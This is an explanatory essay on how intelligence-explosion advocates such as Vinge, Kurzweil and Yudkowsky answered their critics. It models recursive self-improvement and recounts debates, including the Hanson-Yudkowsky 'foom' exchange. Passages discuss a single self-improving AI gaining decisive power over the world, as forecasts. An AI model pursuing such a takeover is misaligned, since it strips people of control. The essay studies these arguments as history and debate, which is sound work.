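# How singularity advocates have treated critics of the intelligence explosion

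## What it would mean to seek out counter-arguments

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and the future can no longer be foreseen. Most versions of the prediction rest on an intelligence explosion, in which a machine that can design better machines sets off a rapid rise in intelligence because each new machine is a better designer than the last. The idea dates from the 1960s, and since the 1990s a loose movement has argued that it could happen soon and that people should prepare for it. For most of that time there was very little to measure, so the forecast rested on argument. It therefore matters whether its supporters looked for counter-arguments and how they responded to the ones they received.

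### Where the terms come from

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and he thought it would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

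The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its lasting name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could arrive by several routes, including computer networks that "wake up" and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected progress by any of them to escape human control very quickly, perhaps within a month or two, or even a day. After that, he thought, existing models of the world would be useless.

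Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next one easier or faster, drives the intelligence explosion. A program that helps engineers write code is AI improving AI, but there is no explosion unless the gains compound. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a quantity that becomes infinite in finite time, and borrowing the word has caused confusion. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise far beyond the human level, an intelligence singularity as infinite intelligence in finite time, and a speed explosion as rapid growth in computing resources, which need not make anything more intelligent. He thought that physics probably rules out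 infinite intelligence, but that would not rule out an intelligence explosion.

Usage had loosened much further by 2026. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* describes how technology executives used the vocabulary that year. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was "in the foothills" of the singularity. In July, Sam Altman of OpenAI said it was already under way, and Elon Musk agreed. Yet Altman's June 2025 essay had described only a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement, which it distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. An objection to one of these claims may not refute the others.

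### Who the advocates are

Here, an advocate is anyone who argues that an intelligence explosion is likely enough to plan for, whether they welcome or fear it. A sceptic is anyone who argues that it is unlikely or far off, or that the arguments for it are bad.

The best-known optimist is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human and machine intelligence to merge around 2045, a date he bases on long exponential trends in technology. More anxious advocates include Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Much of their argument took place on LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI that opened in 2009. Academic philosophers, including David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, joined the discussion, as did funders from effective altruism, the movement to do the most good with given resources.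 Open Philanthropy, one of the largest of these funders, published a detailed model of takeoff by Tom Davidson in 2023. Forecasting groups such as the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, set out the idea as a series of dated milestones.

The latest group works inside the AI companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026 and published it in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). In his introduction he wrote that the early stages of the singularity had evidently begun. He also described himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and an agent behind it, a double role that Good and Vinge did not have.

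Singularity advocates disagree with one another. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) group them as "transformationalists" and find them openly divided over when and how general AI will arrive and whether it will be good or bad. They distinguish a strong form of the belief, that the transformation is inevitable, from a weak form, that it is merely likely. Kurzweil holds the strong form and Bostrom, by his explicit statements, the weak one. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil's smooth curves are hard to reconcile with Good's sudden upswing, and with Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what comes after the singularity.

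They disagree just as sharply about takeoff speed. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) note that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 of "months or years, or days or seconds", and that Bostrom found days or weeks plausible in 2014. Davidson and Houlden themselves give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will fit into less than one year, and only about a 20% chance that more than ten years will.

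The singularity movement has no single policy towards critics, and no central body that could adopt one. A philosopher who invited replies in a journal is not responsible for someone else's sneer in a comment thread, nor does the commenter share credit for the philosopher's courtesy. The record of each person and institution has to be examined separately.

### The dispute in one model

Much of the argument depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI leads to more and better research on AI, but as the easy discoveries are used up, each further improvement takes more research to find. Economists who study innovation have a standard way to model this, and a simplified version is enough to show where most of the objections fit.

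Let S be the level of AI software and R the research input. Then

growth rate of S = constant × Rᵃ / Sᵇ

The exponent *a* measures how strongly extra research speeds progress, and *b* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. While humans do the research, research effort R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, R is proportional to the software level S, so the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(*a* − *b*). Each doubling of software then takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the one before. Growth therefore speeds up only if *a* is larger than *b*, or equivalently if the ratio r = *a*/*b* is above 1.

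Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling of AI software | a = 1, b = 0.5 (r = 2) | a = 1, b = 2 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 96 months |

With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit within about 41 months. With r = 0.5, software still improves without limit, but four doublings take fifteen years. At exactly r = 1, the doublings would come every 12 months forever. Both columns assume diminishing returns, but they differ in whether the difficulty of the next doubling grows faster than the workforce available to tackle it.

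The infinite result in the first column is an artefact of the equation, since real software must hit some limit. Davidson and Houlden therefore let r fall a little with each doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling. They guess that this ceiling lies between six and sixteen factors of ten above the first AI that can fully automate AI research.

The ratio r is the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and researchers can try to measure it today. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, collects estimates of r by the research group Epoch. The central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability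 problems. They fall on both sides of 1, the threshold above which software progress could accelerate. They also come from periods when rapid growth in computing power helped software improve, and a software-only explosion would not have that help.

In an early statement of the case, quoted by Hutter, Yudkowsky argued in 1996 that if computing speed doubles every two years of work, and the computers do the work, then the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. In the model above, this means a = 1 and b = 0, so discoveries never get harder. That was an obvious assumption for sceptics to challenge.

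### Where the objections enter

The objection from diminishing returns, which the philosopher David Thorstad and others have argued forcefully, is a claim about *b*. An advocate can answer it only by arguing about the size of *b* relative to *a*, not by pointing out that computers keep getting faster.

The argument that computing power is scarce concerns *a*. Researchers need machines to test ideas on, and a thousand times as many AI researchers sharing the same machines will not make a thousand times the progress. Davidson and Houlden account for this by giving labour and computing power fixed exponents, so that more of one can always partly make up for less of the other. They rightly flag this assumption as important. If experiments and ideas are strict complements, a fixed stock of chips caps research input no matter how many AI researchers there are.

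The simple equation does not account for slow experiments, because it contains no delays. Training a new AI system can take months, and a doubling that depends on a new training run cannot finish before the run does. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress also reduces the compute needed for training runs and experiments, so developers could shorten them as they go. This is plausible, but it would use some of the gains for speed instead of capability.

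Some sceptics reject S itself. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney see "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Advocates who build models have a partial answer. Forethought counts software as doubled when its cognitive output rises as much as it would from doubling its efficiency, so the model needs only a measure of useful research output, not a general ladder of intelligence. But converting a gain in capability into an equivalent number of copies takes guesswork. Some of Davidson and Houlden's evidence pointed to 1.7 and some to 2.5, and they settled on 2. If AI remains very bad at one necessary part of research, R never becomes proportional to S, and the feedback loop does not close.

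Davidson and Houlden's own estimate shows how much depends on such choices. They start from 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to about 4 to account for gains in capability and improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would lose the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware brings, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen over time. They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that claims on this question rest on weak data and misspecified models.

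A value of r just above 1 also means only slight acceleration at first. At Davidson and Houlden's median settings, *a* is about 0.3 and each early doubling would take only about 3% less time than the last. Nearly all the speed in that case comes from the jump when AI takes over the research, which they put at eightfold for software. Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. In a case Forethought works through with r = 0.7, progress eventually slows, but the first doubling takes one month and software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. A sceptic who shows that r is below 1 has therefore refuted runaway acceleration but not a year of fast progress, and an advocate must do more than defend that year to make the case for a runaway.

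### What would count as engagement

The least demanding test is whether an advocate lists objections and says what the world would look like if they were right. An advocate can easily pass it with weak objections. Hosting critics, on a stage or in print, is harder because the host no longer controls what they say. Answering the strongest version of a criticism is harder still. Readers can use the model to check whether a reply to an argument about *b* was actually about *b*.

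Advocates can also commission criticism or offer prizes for it, though the payer usually also picks the judges. They can bet, which lets a sceptic win money, but most bets settle a date or a benchmark score and don't test the proposed mechanism of an intelligence explosion. The last test is whether anyone changed a forecast. Since forecasts also change in response to news, a revision is evidence of listening when the forecaster names the argument that prompted it. An advocate who moves a date closer after criticism may have listened as well as one who moves it later.

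The signs of dismissal are ignoring or mocking critics, attributing their criticism to their motives, demanding that they read a large literature before they speak, and suppressing what they write. The demand for prior reading is the hardest to judge, because the literature sometimes does contain the answer. In that case a link to the right page is a good reply, whereas telling a critic to read several hundred pages is a way of ending the conversation.

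People on every side of the wider argument about AI commonly explain their opponents' views by motive. Fisher and Severini cite the investor Marc Andreessen, who sorted those who fear AI into naive ideologues and self-interested opportunists, and the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who traced techno-optimism to an authoritarian-friendly political ideology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to mood, and described himself as "mildly depressed". Sceptics of the singularity do it too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, responding to the executives' claims of July 2026, told readers not to take them seriously, partly because making outlandish claims is part of a chief executive's job. But in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus also went through several definitions of the word and argued that none had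 yet been met, and a reader can accept that argument while discarding the jibe.

Published exchanges are an unrepresentative sample of how advocates treated critics. Critics who got no reply, or who dismissed the argument without writing about it, left little trace, and most private correspondence remains unpublished. Advocates also ran many of the venues where the debates took place and kept the archives. On balance, the surviving record probably makes advocates look more engaged with critics than they were, although public rows are also more likely to survive in it than quiet changes of mind.

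The manner of a reply also doesn't settle who was right. An advocate could correctly answer the objection that nothing physical can grow to infinity with one rude line, because the growth in question is finite. In the r = 2 case above, the first six doublings multiply software 64-fold in about 36 months. A long and gracious reply to Thorstad would have failed if it never mentioned how fast discoveries get harder.

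## 1993 to 2012: How Vinge, Kurzweil and the Singularity Summits met their critics

In August 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's singularity. Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) that conversations on the subject rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998) limited each comment to 1,500 words. Vinge would reply, and then anyone could join a two-week debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to escape the limits of human biology.

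Hanson invited comments from a wide range of people, including I. J. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economist Hal Varian, but none of those four sent one. Thirteen people did, including Hanson, and most were transhumanists or science-fiction writers. Vinge's commenters therefore already took the idea seriously, but their criticism was not gentle.

### What the 1998 critics said, and what Vinge answered

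Hanson's own comment was the most damaging to the idea of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that some people imagine an engineer whose job is to repeatedly make himself 1% smarter. If that job stays equally hard, he finishes each round faster than the last and his intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. But people usually make the easiest improvements first, so the job gets harder. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers far more productive for decades, yet Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had not sped up, because chips had become harder to design. In the earlier model, Hanson was arguing that *b* is well above zero.

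The philosopher Max More doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to anything much smarter. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and have not worked out how to raise it. Even a superintelligence, he argued, would have to wait for experiments, find money and work with slower people and organisations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen objected to a different claim, that the world after the singularity is unknowable. Bostrom noted that if this were true, nobody would have any reason to try to steer towards a good outcome. Nielsen added that we already know, from physics and the theory of computation, some things that no AI could do.

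Yudkowsky, then a teenager, took the opposite view in his comment. He described the singularity as inevitable and good, and warned readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity".

Vinge conceded most on unknowability. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that humans could understand a superhuman mind at least in outline. He wrote that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but that he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. By his account, this change began before Hanson's comment. He also noticed that Yudkowsky's essay appealed to him strongly, and he treated this as a reason for caution because many successful ideologies had claimed to be both good and inevitable.

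In his reply to More, Vinge also argued against himself by imagining how someone in 2050 might explain why the singularity had obviously never been going to happen. The explanation he proposed was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the rule that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then improve software by the same fixed amount, and progress would never accelerate. Vinge did not assert that the rule was true. He said he would bet on it if building large systems remained ordinary, deterministic software engineering, but that the singularity was probably coming if engineers turned to less predictable methods resembling biology. Developers now train the most capable AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, which fits the second possibility, although it is little evidence of how fast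 one improvement leads to the next.

The exchange broke down over speed. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson reported that Vinge had mostly satisfied him about "unknowable" and made timing the central issue. Vinge said he expected a fast transition because machines can run simulations faster than brains can. In the selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson raised two objections to this reasoning. Human progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. The programmer Hal Finney replied that computers might still supply too little of the world's total thinking to make a difference. Hanson answered that even if computing power set the pace, he could get a doubling perhaps every two years, and he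 was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Vinge did not address the argument in his next post. He restated his claim that superhuman intelligence was plausible within some years and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than past advances. He ranked a very fast takeoff as the first outcome and "no Singularity", because people never learn to manage complex software, as the second. Hanson gave up the same day with "O.K. Uncle". He concluded that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing and speed, but that "he is not willing to elaborate on or defend them".

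That verdict is harsh on someone who had replied to every commenter and whose university duties left him little time. Vinge had told Hanson beforehand that he might be slow or brief, and Hanson (1998) passed this on to the list in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*. The verdict is still fair on the point at issue, because although Vinge put "no Singularity" second on his own list, which few advocates would have done, he did not answer Hanson's argument about diminishing returns.

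Yudkowsky thought it hardly mattered whether Vinge defended himself. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) told Hanson that "Vinge isn't the person who invented the Singularity, he's the person who noticed it". He was right in principle, because an argument's soundness does not depend on its author. But Hanson worried that without an agreed version to examine, the singularity "becomes all things to all people", and a critic who refutes one version will face another.

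Hanson called Yudkowsky's 1996 argument that computers designing computers would halve each doubling time the closest thing he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth. But he objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in hardware doubling times, and that no one would expect twice as many chip researchers next year to halve the doubling time. In the posts collected by Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario "does not describe a plausible situation". He said he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and that he now put more weight on nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. He also said he believed in the singularity partly because he thought he could build it himself. He expected to need no more than five years, given as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the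 scale of the Manhattan Project.

Yudkowsky had dropped the argument that Hanson attacked but kept its conclusion. This can be honest if the other arguments are good enough, but Hanson could not check a forecast that rested on Yudkowsky's confidence in his own ability. The two began debating the question again, at much greater length, in 2008.

### Vinge imagines being wrong

Nine years later Vinge devoted a whole talk to the possibility he had ranked second. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, hosted it. The foundation had already hosted a more hostile speaker, the novelist Bruce Sterling, who it said treated the singularity partly as "a fond fantasy worth cruel dismemberment" (Long Now Foundation, 2004).

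Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described an "Age of Failed Dreams" that begins when software projects meant to exploit more powerful hardware fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Demand for better chips then falls, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. By 2040, ageing enthusiasts in old people's homes are asking where the singularity went. Vinge sketched three longer futures that could follow: a return to nuclear confrontation, a golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a repeating cycle of disaster and recovery. He found the cycle much more plausible than the golden age.

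The talk easily passes the least demanding test of engagement, but Vinge did not change his forecast. In his notes, he told readers who came across them out of context that he still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. The failure he imagined also did not address Hanson's objection. In the Age of Failed Dreams, software never reaches the human level, whereas Hanson's engineer reaches it and then finds each further step harder.

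### Kurzweil's critics in print, and his bet

Kurzweil answered critics more often than Vinge did, and he did so in venues that others controlled. The Discovery Institute, best known for promoting intelligent design, published *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), which grew out of a panel at a 1998 technology conference. In the book, the philosopher John Searle, the biologists Michael Denton and Thomas Ray, and the mathematician William Dembski criticised Kurzweil's view of machine minds, and he replied to each of them separately.

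Searle made the best-known criticism. He argued that a computer only manipulates symbols, so a machine that beats the world chess champion does not understand chess. Kurzweil replied that no single neuron understands anything either, and that understanding can belong to a whole system. Philosophers still dispute this, but the forecast doesn't depend on which of them was right, because a machine that designed better machines without understanding anything would set off the same explosion. In the book, Kurzweil was willing to argue with serious opponents, but mostly about consciousness and the nature of life, and hardly at all about whether improvements get harder to find.

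The same year, Kurzweil bet money on one of his predicted dates. In 2002 Wired described the new Long Bets project as a way for any sceptic to challenge a grand forecast by asking the forecaster to bet on it. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, made the first such bet, against Kurzweil. Kapor predicted that by 2029 no computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. He thought that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a life to draw on, and that a patient judge would expose a machine that lacked them. Kurzweil expected scientists to copy the brain's methods well enough to build a machine that passed. Both men published their reasons, and Kurzweil also published a response to Kapor's.

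*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the terms, which are far stricter than those of most tests under Turing's name:

- Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a trial.
- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.
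- Each side appoints one member of the committee that runs the test, and those two choose a third. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses.

Kurzweil wins if a computer passes both tests before the end of 2029. A session consists of at least three trials, and the two men left details such as how to combine the results to the committee. They barred anyone whose intelligence is enhanced by a machine, including an outside computer, from serving as a judge. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity the winner names.

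Kurzweil has rejected a dubious claim that would have helped his case. In 2014 the organisers of a public contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil tried it, found it lacking and posted the transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He said he expected a long run of such claims before a real pass.

The bet was still open in October 2025, and Kurzweil was the favourite. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 525 forecasters together gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass this particular test before 2030 (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). If Kurzweil wins, he will have been right about a date that many people thought absurd in 2002. But a machine can talk like a person for two hours without being able to improve itself, and the bet did not cover what would happen after a machine passed.

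### A chapter of objections and the complexity brake

Kurzweil's best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), has a long chapter of replies to critics. He sorted their objections into more than a dozen types, including the "criticism from Malthus", that exponential trends run out of resources, and criticisms from software, the brain's complexity, consciousness, government regulation and religion. He named many of the critics and quoted some at length. On Malthus, he agreed that every trend has a limit, but argued from physics that the limits of computation lie far beyond the human level. That is a good answer to people who think they can refute him just by showing that growth can't be infinite. None of his headings covers the objection that each discovery makes the next one harder, though those on software and the brain's complexity come close.

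Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had also founded an institute for brain research, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made that objection prominently in October 2011, in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that faster hardware is not enough, because running today's software faster does not make it smarter. Smarter software, they said, requires a scientific understanding of how human thought works, and that kind of understanding does not grow exponentially. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, an effect Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". They did not call a singularity impossible, but they doubted that it would come by 2045 and expected people still to be wondering about it at the end of the century.

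Kurzweil's reply, *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*, appeared in the same magazine about a week later. He began by complaining that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, since Allen had cited only a 2001 essay. Kurzweil said he had written the book specifically to answer criticisms of his earlier work. This is a milder form of the demand that critics do the reading first, because Kurzweil also gave those answers in his reply.

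To show that software improves, Kurzweil used an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. Kurzweil also argued that the brain's complexity is limited, because the human genome holds about 50 million bytes of information once compressed, and only about half of that concerns the brain. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, and that Allen and Greaves were wrong to picture an endless supply of unique structures, each needing its own study.

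This only partly answers the claim that understanding gets harder as it advances. The genome argument is relevant, since a brain built from a short set of instructions cannot keep producing new principles forever. But the length of the instructions is a poor guide to how hard it is to work out what they produce. A few lines of code can generate behaviour that takes mathematicians years to explain, and a genome acts through a body and an environment that the 50 million bytes leave out.

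Grötschel's figure more plainly fails to address Allen and Greaves's claim that each step takes more effort than the last. A gain of 43,000 times in fifteen years is about one doubling a year, which refutes the idea that software stands still. To answer Allen and Greaves, though, Kurzweil needed to know how much research had gone into those doublings, and he gave no figure. Grötschel's example comes from linear programming, for which Epoch later estimated r at only 1.1. Kurzweil could have cited such an estimate, but it would have been a much weaker defence than a factor of 43,000.

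Allen and Greaves's second step has held up less well than their third. They assumed that smart software would have to wait for a science of the mind, and Kurzweil did not dispute this because he expected brain research to supply one. The language models that now make him the favourite to win his bet came from training on huge amounts of text, without anyone first working out how people think. But progress could get harder in AI research as well as in neuroscience, so the argument about rising difficulty still stands even though the example failed.

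### The Singularity Summits

Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, the movement's own conference, at Stanford in 2006. The Singularity Institute ran it every year until 2012. The organisers invited critics, especially at first. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben spoke in 2006, the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 2007 and the science journalist John Horgan in 2008.

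Hofstadter, the best-known sceptic of the four, called his talk *Trying to Muse Rationally about the Singularity Scenario*. He found the subject hard either to dismiss or to respect. In an interview the following year he compared the ideas of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec to good food blended with dog excrement, so that nobody could separate the good from the bad. McKibben objected more to the goal than to the forecast. He had already argued in his book *Enough* that people should refuse to re-engineer themselves. Brooks stated his disagreement in his title, *The Singularity: A Period, Not an Event*. Horgan argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that neuroscientists had no idea how the brain turns electrical activity into thought, and that the singularity was closer to religion than to science.

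The speaker lists for the seven Summits contain 139 slots, counting a person once for each year they spoke. These four filled one slot each, or about 3% of the total. A generous count adds speakers known, then or later, for doubting some important part of the forecast: Hanson (twice), More, Nielsen, Marcus, the professional sceptic Michael Shermer, the economist Tyler Cowen, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. That brings the total to thirteen slots, or about 9%. Both figures depend on who counts as a sceptic, and many of the other speakers talked about biology, robotics or ageing without taking a side on the singularity. Still, a visitor would have heard far more speakers who took the forecast for granted than speakers who attacked it. The organisers gave critics of real standing a platform, which is more than most movements do for their opponents,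 but they did not build the event around the disagreement.

Critics and advocates kept arguing after appearing on the same programme. When Horgan attacked the singularity again in *Scientific American* in 2010, Singularity Hub, a news site sympathetic to Kurzweil, answered that the field needed better critics. That was partly fair, because Horgan's comparison of the singularity to a religion was not new and didn't show that the forecast was false. His point about neuroscience was more substantial, and it resembled the one that Allen and Greaves would make a year later. Advocates who wanted a stronger critic could also have turned to Hanson, who had spoken at the Summit the year before, and to his 1998 argument about the engineer who runs out of easy improvements.

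Kurzweil shows no sign of having changed a forecast because of a critic. In 1999 he gave 2029 as the date when a machine would pass the Turing test, and in 2005 he gave 2045 for the singularity. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. In 2010 he graded his own predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of 147 correct or essentially correct. Criticism did influence his writing, and by his own account it was the reason for the 2005 book. Keeping a forecast is reasonable if it is right, and 2029 looks far better now than it did to Kapor. The 2045 date depends much more on what happens after machines reach the human level, and he never gave Hanson, or Allen and Greaves, an estimate of how fast further progress gets harder.

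## 2008 to 2013: The debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Ten years after they first clashed over Vinge's singularity, Hanson and Yudkowsky were writing for the same blog, Overcoming Bias. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sponsored the blog, which dealt with errors in human reasoning. According to Wikipedia's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, they were its principal contributors from 2006 to 2009. They argued there about the intelligence explosion in June 2008, and then in dozens of posts that November and December. The economist James Miller and the researcher Carl Shulman contributed guest posts.

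*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collected these posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. The book is 730 pages long (Haggstrom, 2013), and Yudkowsky's institute, by then called MIRI, gave it away for free. "Foom" was their nickname for an AI's sudden rise to overwhelming power.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that almost nothing in history would match its impact, and that some people should already be working on how to make it safe. Hanson attributed their largest disagreement to different estimates of the chance that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

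### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky began with what he called optimisation power, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's atoms would almost never produce anything that could carry a passenger, so whatever designs cars must have a great deal of this power. Natural selection has it too, but human engineers work far faster.

Yudkowsky then distinguished a design process from the things it designs. Evolution produced cats, for example, but cats do not change how evolution works. Scientists make discoveries that lead to further discoveries, but they do it with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. A few developments did improve the design process itself, such as sex in biology and writing and science in human history, and he argued that each began a new era. In his view, an AI that could rewrite all its own code would be the first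 designer with no fixed part.

To show why this matters, he compared ordinary progress to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed. If the wheelbarrow's speed rose in proportion to the distance already covered, a graph of distance over time would show an exponential curve instead of a straight line.

Critics often object that each improvement might take exponentially more work than the last. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection acted on human ancestors with roughly constant strength and did not need exponentially more time for each step up in intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, yet humans dominate the planet. He concluded that fairly small changes in the design of a mind can bring enormous returns. Unlike his 1996 argument about faster computers, this one addresses how quickly improvements get harder to find.

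Whether one insight leads to another depends on how much of the AI's ability each improvement affects. Kaj Sotala, who wrote the book's summary of the debate, gives the example of an AI that makes one of its components 50% better. If that component accounts for 5% of the AI's performance, the whole AI improves by only 2.5%, which may be too little to find the next improvement. If the component accounts for half, the AI improves by 25% and has a much better chance of finding one. Yudkowsky expected such a chain of improvements either to die out or to run away.

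He also argued that a runaway would be quick. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. That range is narrow compared with all possible durations, so he thought an AI capable of reaching superintelligence would probably need either less than a week or more than a century, and that the fast ones would beat the slow ones. This argument is weaker than it looks because it treats every power of ten as about equally likely. Training runs, experiments and chip factories all take weeks to years, so an AI that depended on them could easily end up in the middle of the range.

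Finally, Yudkowsky argued that a single project would win. He pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team has a deep insight, combines it with published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. A company that makes only 1% of the technology it uses gets little from becoming 50% more inventive, because the other 99% still comes from outside. An AI that did its own research, and eventually made its own hardware, would keep nearly all of its gains, so a small lead would become a large one. If a project's researchers thought a thousand times faster than people, a one-day head start would equal nearly three years of human thinking.

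### Hanson's case

Hanson opened with an imaginary business plan. A company called UberTool claims to have found a set of tools that can each improve the others. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's real example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for thinking, including tools for building tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen the potential of computers long before most people, but his team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that the team fell short because a useful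 tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a basement AI should be any more plausible than UberTool.

Hanson based his forecast on perhaps four past jumps in growth: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. If the pattern held, another jump was due within about a century, and it would cut the world economy's doubling time from roughly fifteen years to between a week and a month. But he expected the growth to be widely shared, because later newcomers had gained less of an advantage over everyone else. Humans displaced their closest rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking land and half through neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Britain industrialised first and grew powerful, but it needed trading partners, and other countries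 copied it.

Four events are a small sample, and Hanson did not treat the pattern as a law. When Yudkowsky asked him how surprised he would be if the pattern failed, Hanson put the chance of that between a quarter and a half.

Hanson also thought that minds depend more on what they know than on how they are built. He cited Doug Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, the AI system whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, and went on to build Cyc, a huge store of facts and rules. Hanson admitted that Cyc still did not learn fast. But if he was right about knowledge, a new AI with a brilliant design would still have to learn an enormous amount before it could compete with the rest of the world. He thought that even twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's ability, a millionfold gain in total, would not be enough for it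 to take over.

Finally, he argued that leads don't last, because firms mostly fail to keep their secrets. One team might have thirty insights that its rivals lack, but the rivals will have thirty of their own. Developers who share standards can also use one another's improvements, so a project working alone needs a huge advantage just to keep up with them. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, software copies of scanned human brains, and he thought the leading emulation project would be at most about a year ahead of the next.

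### Where they answered each other

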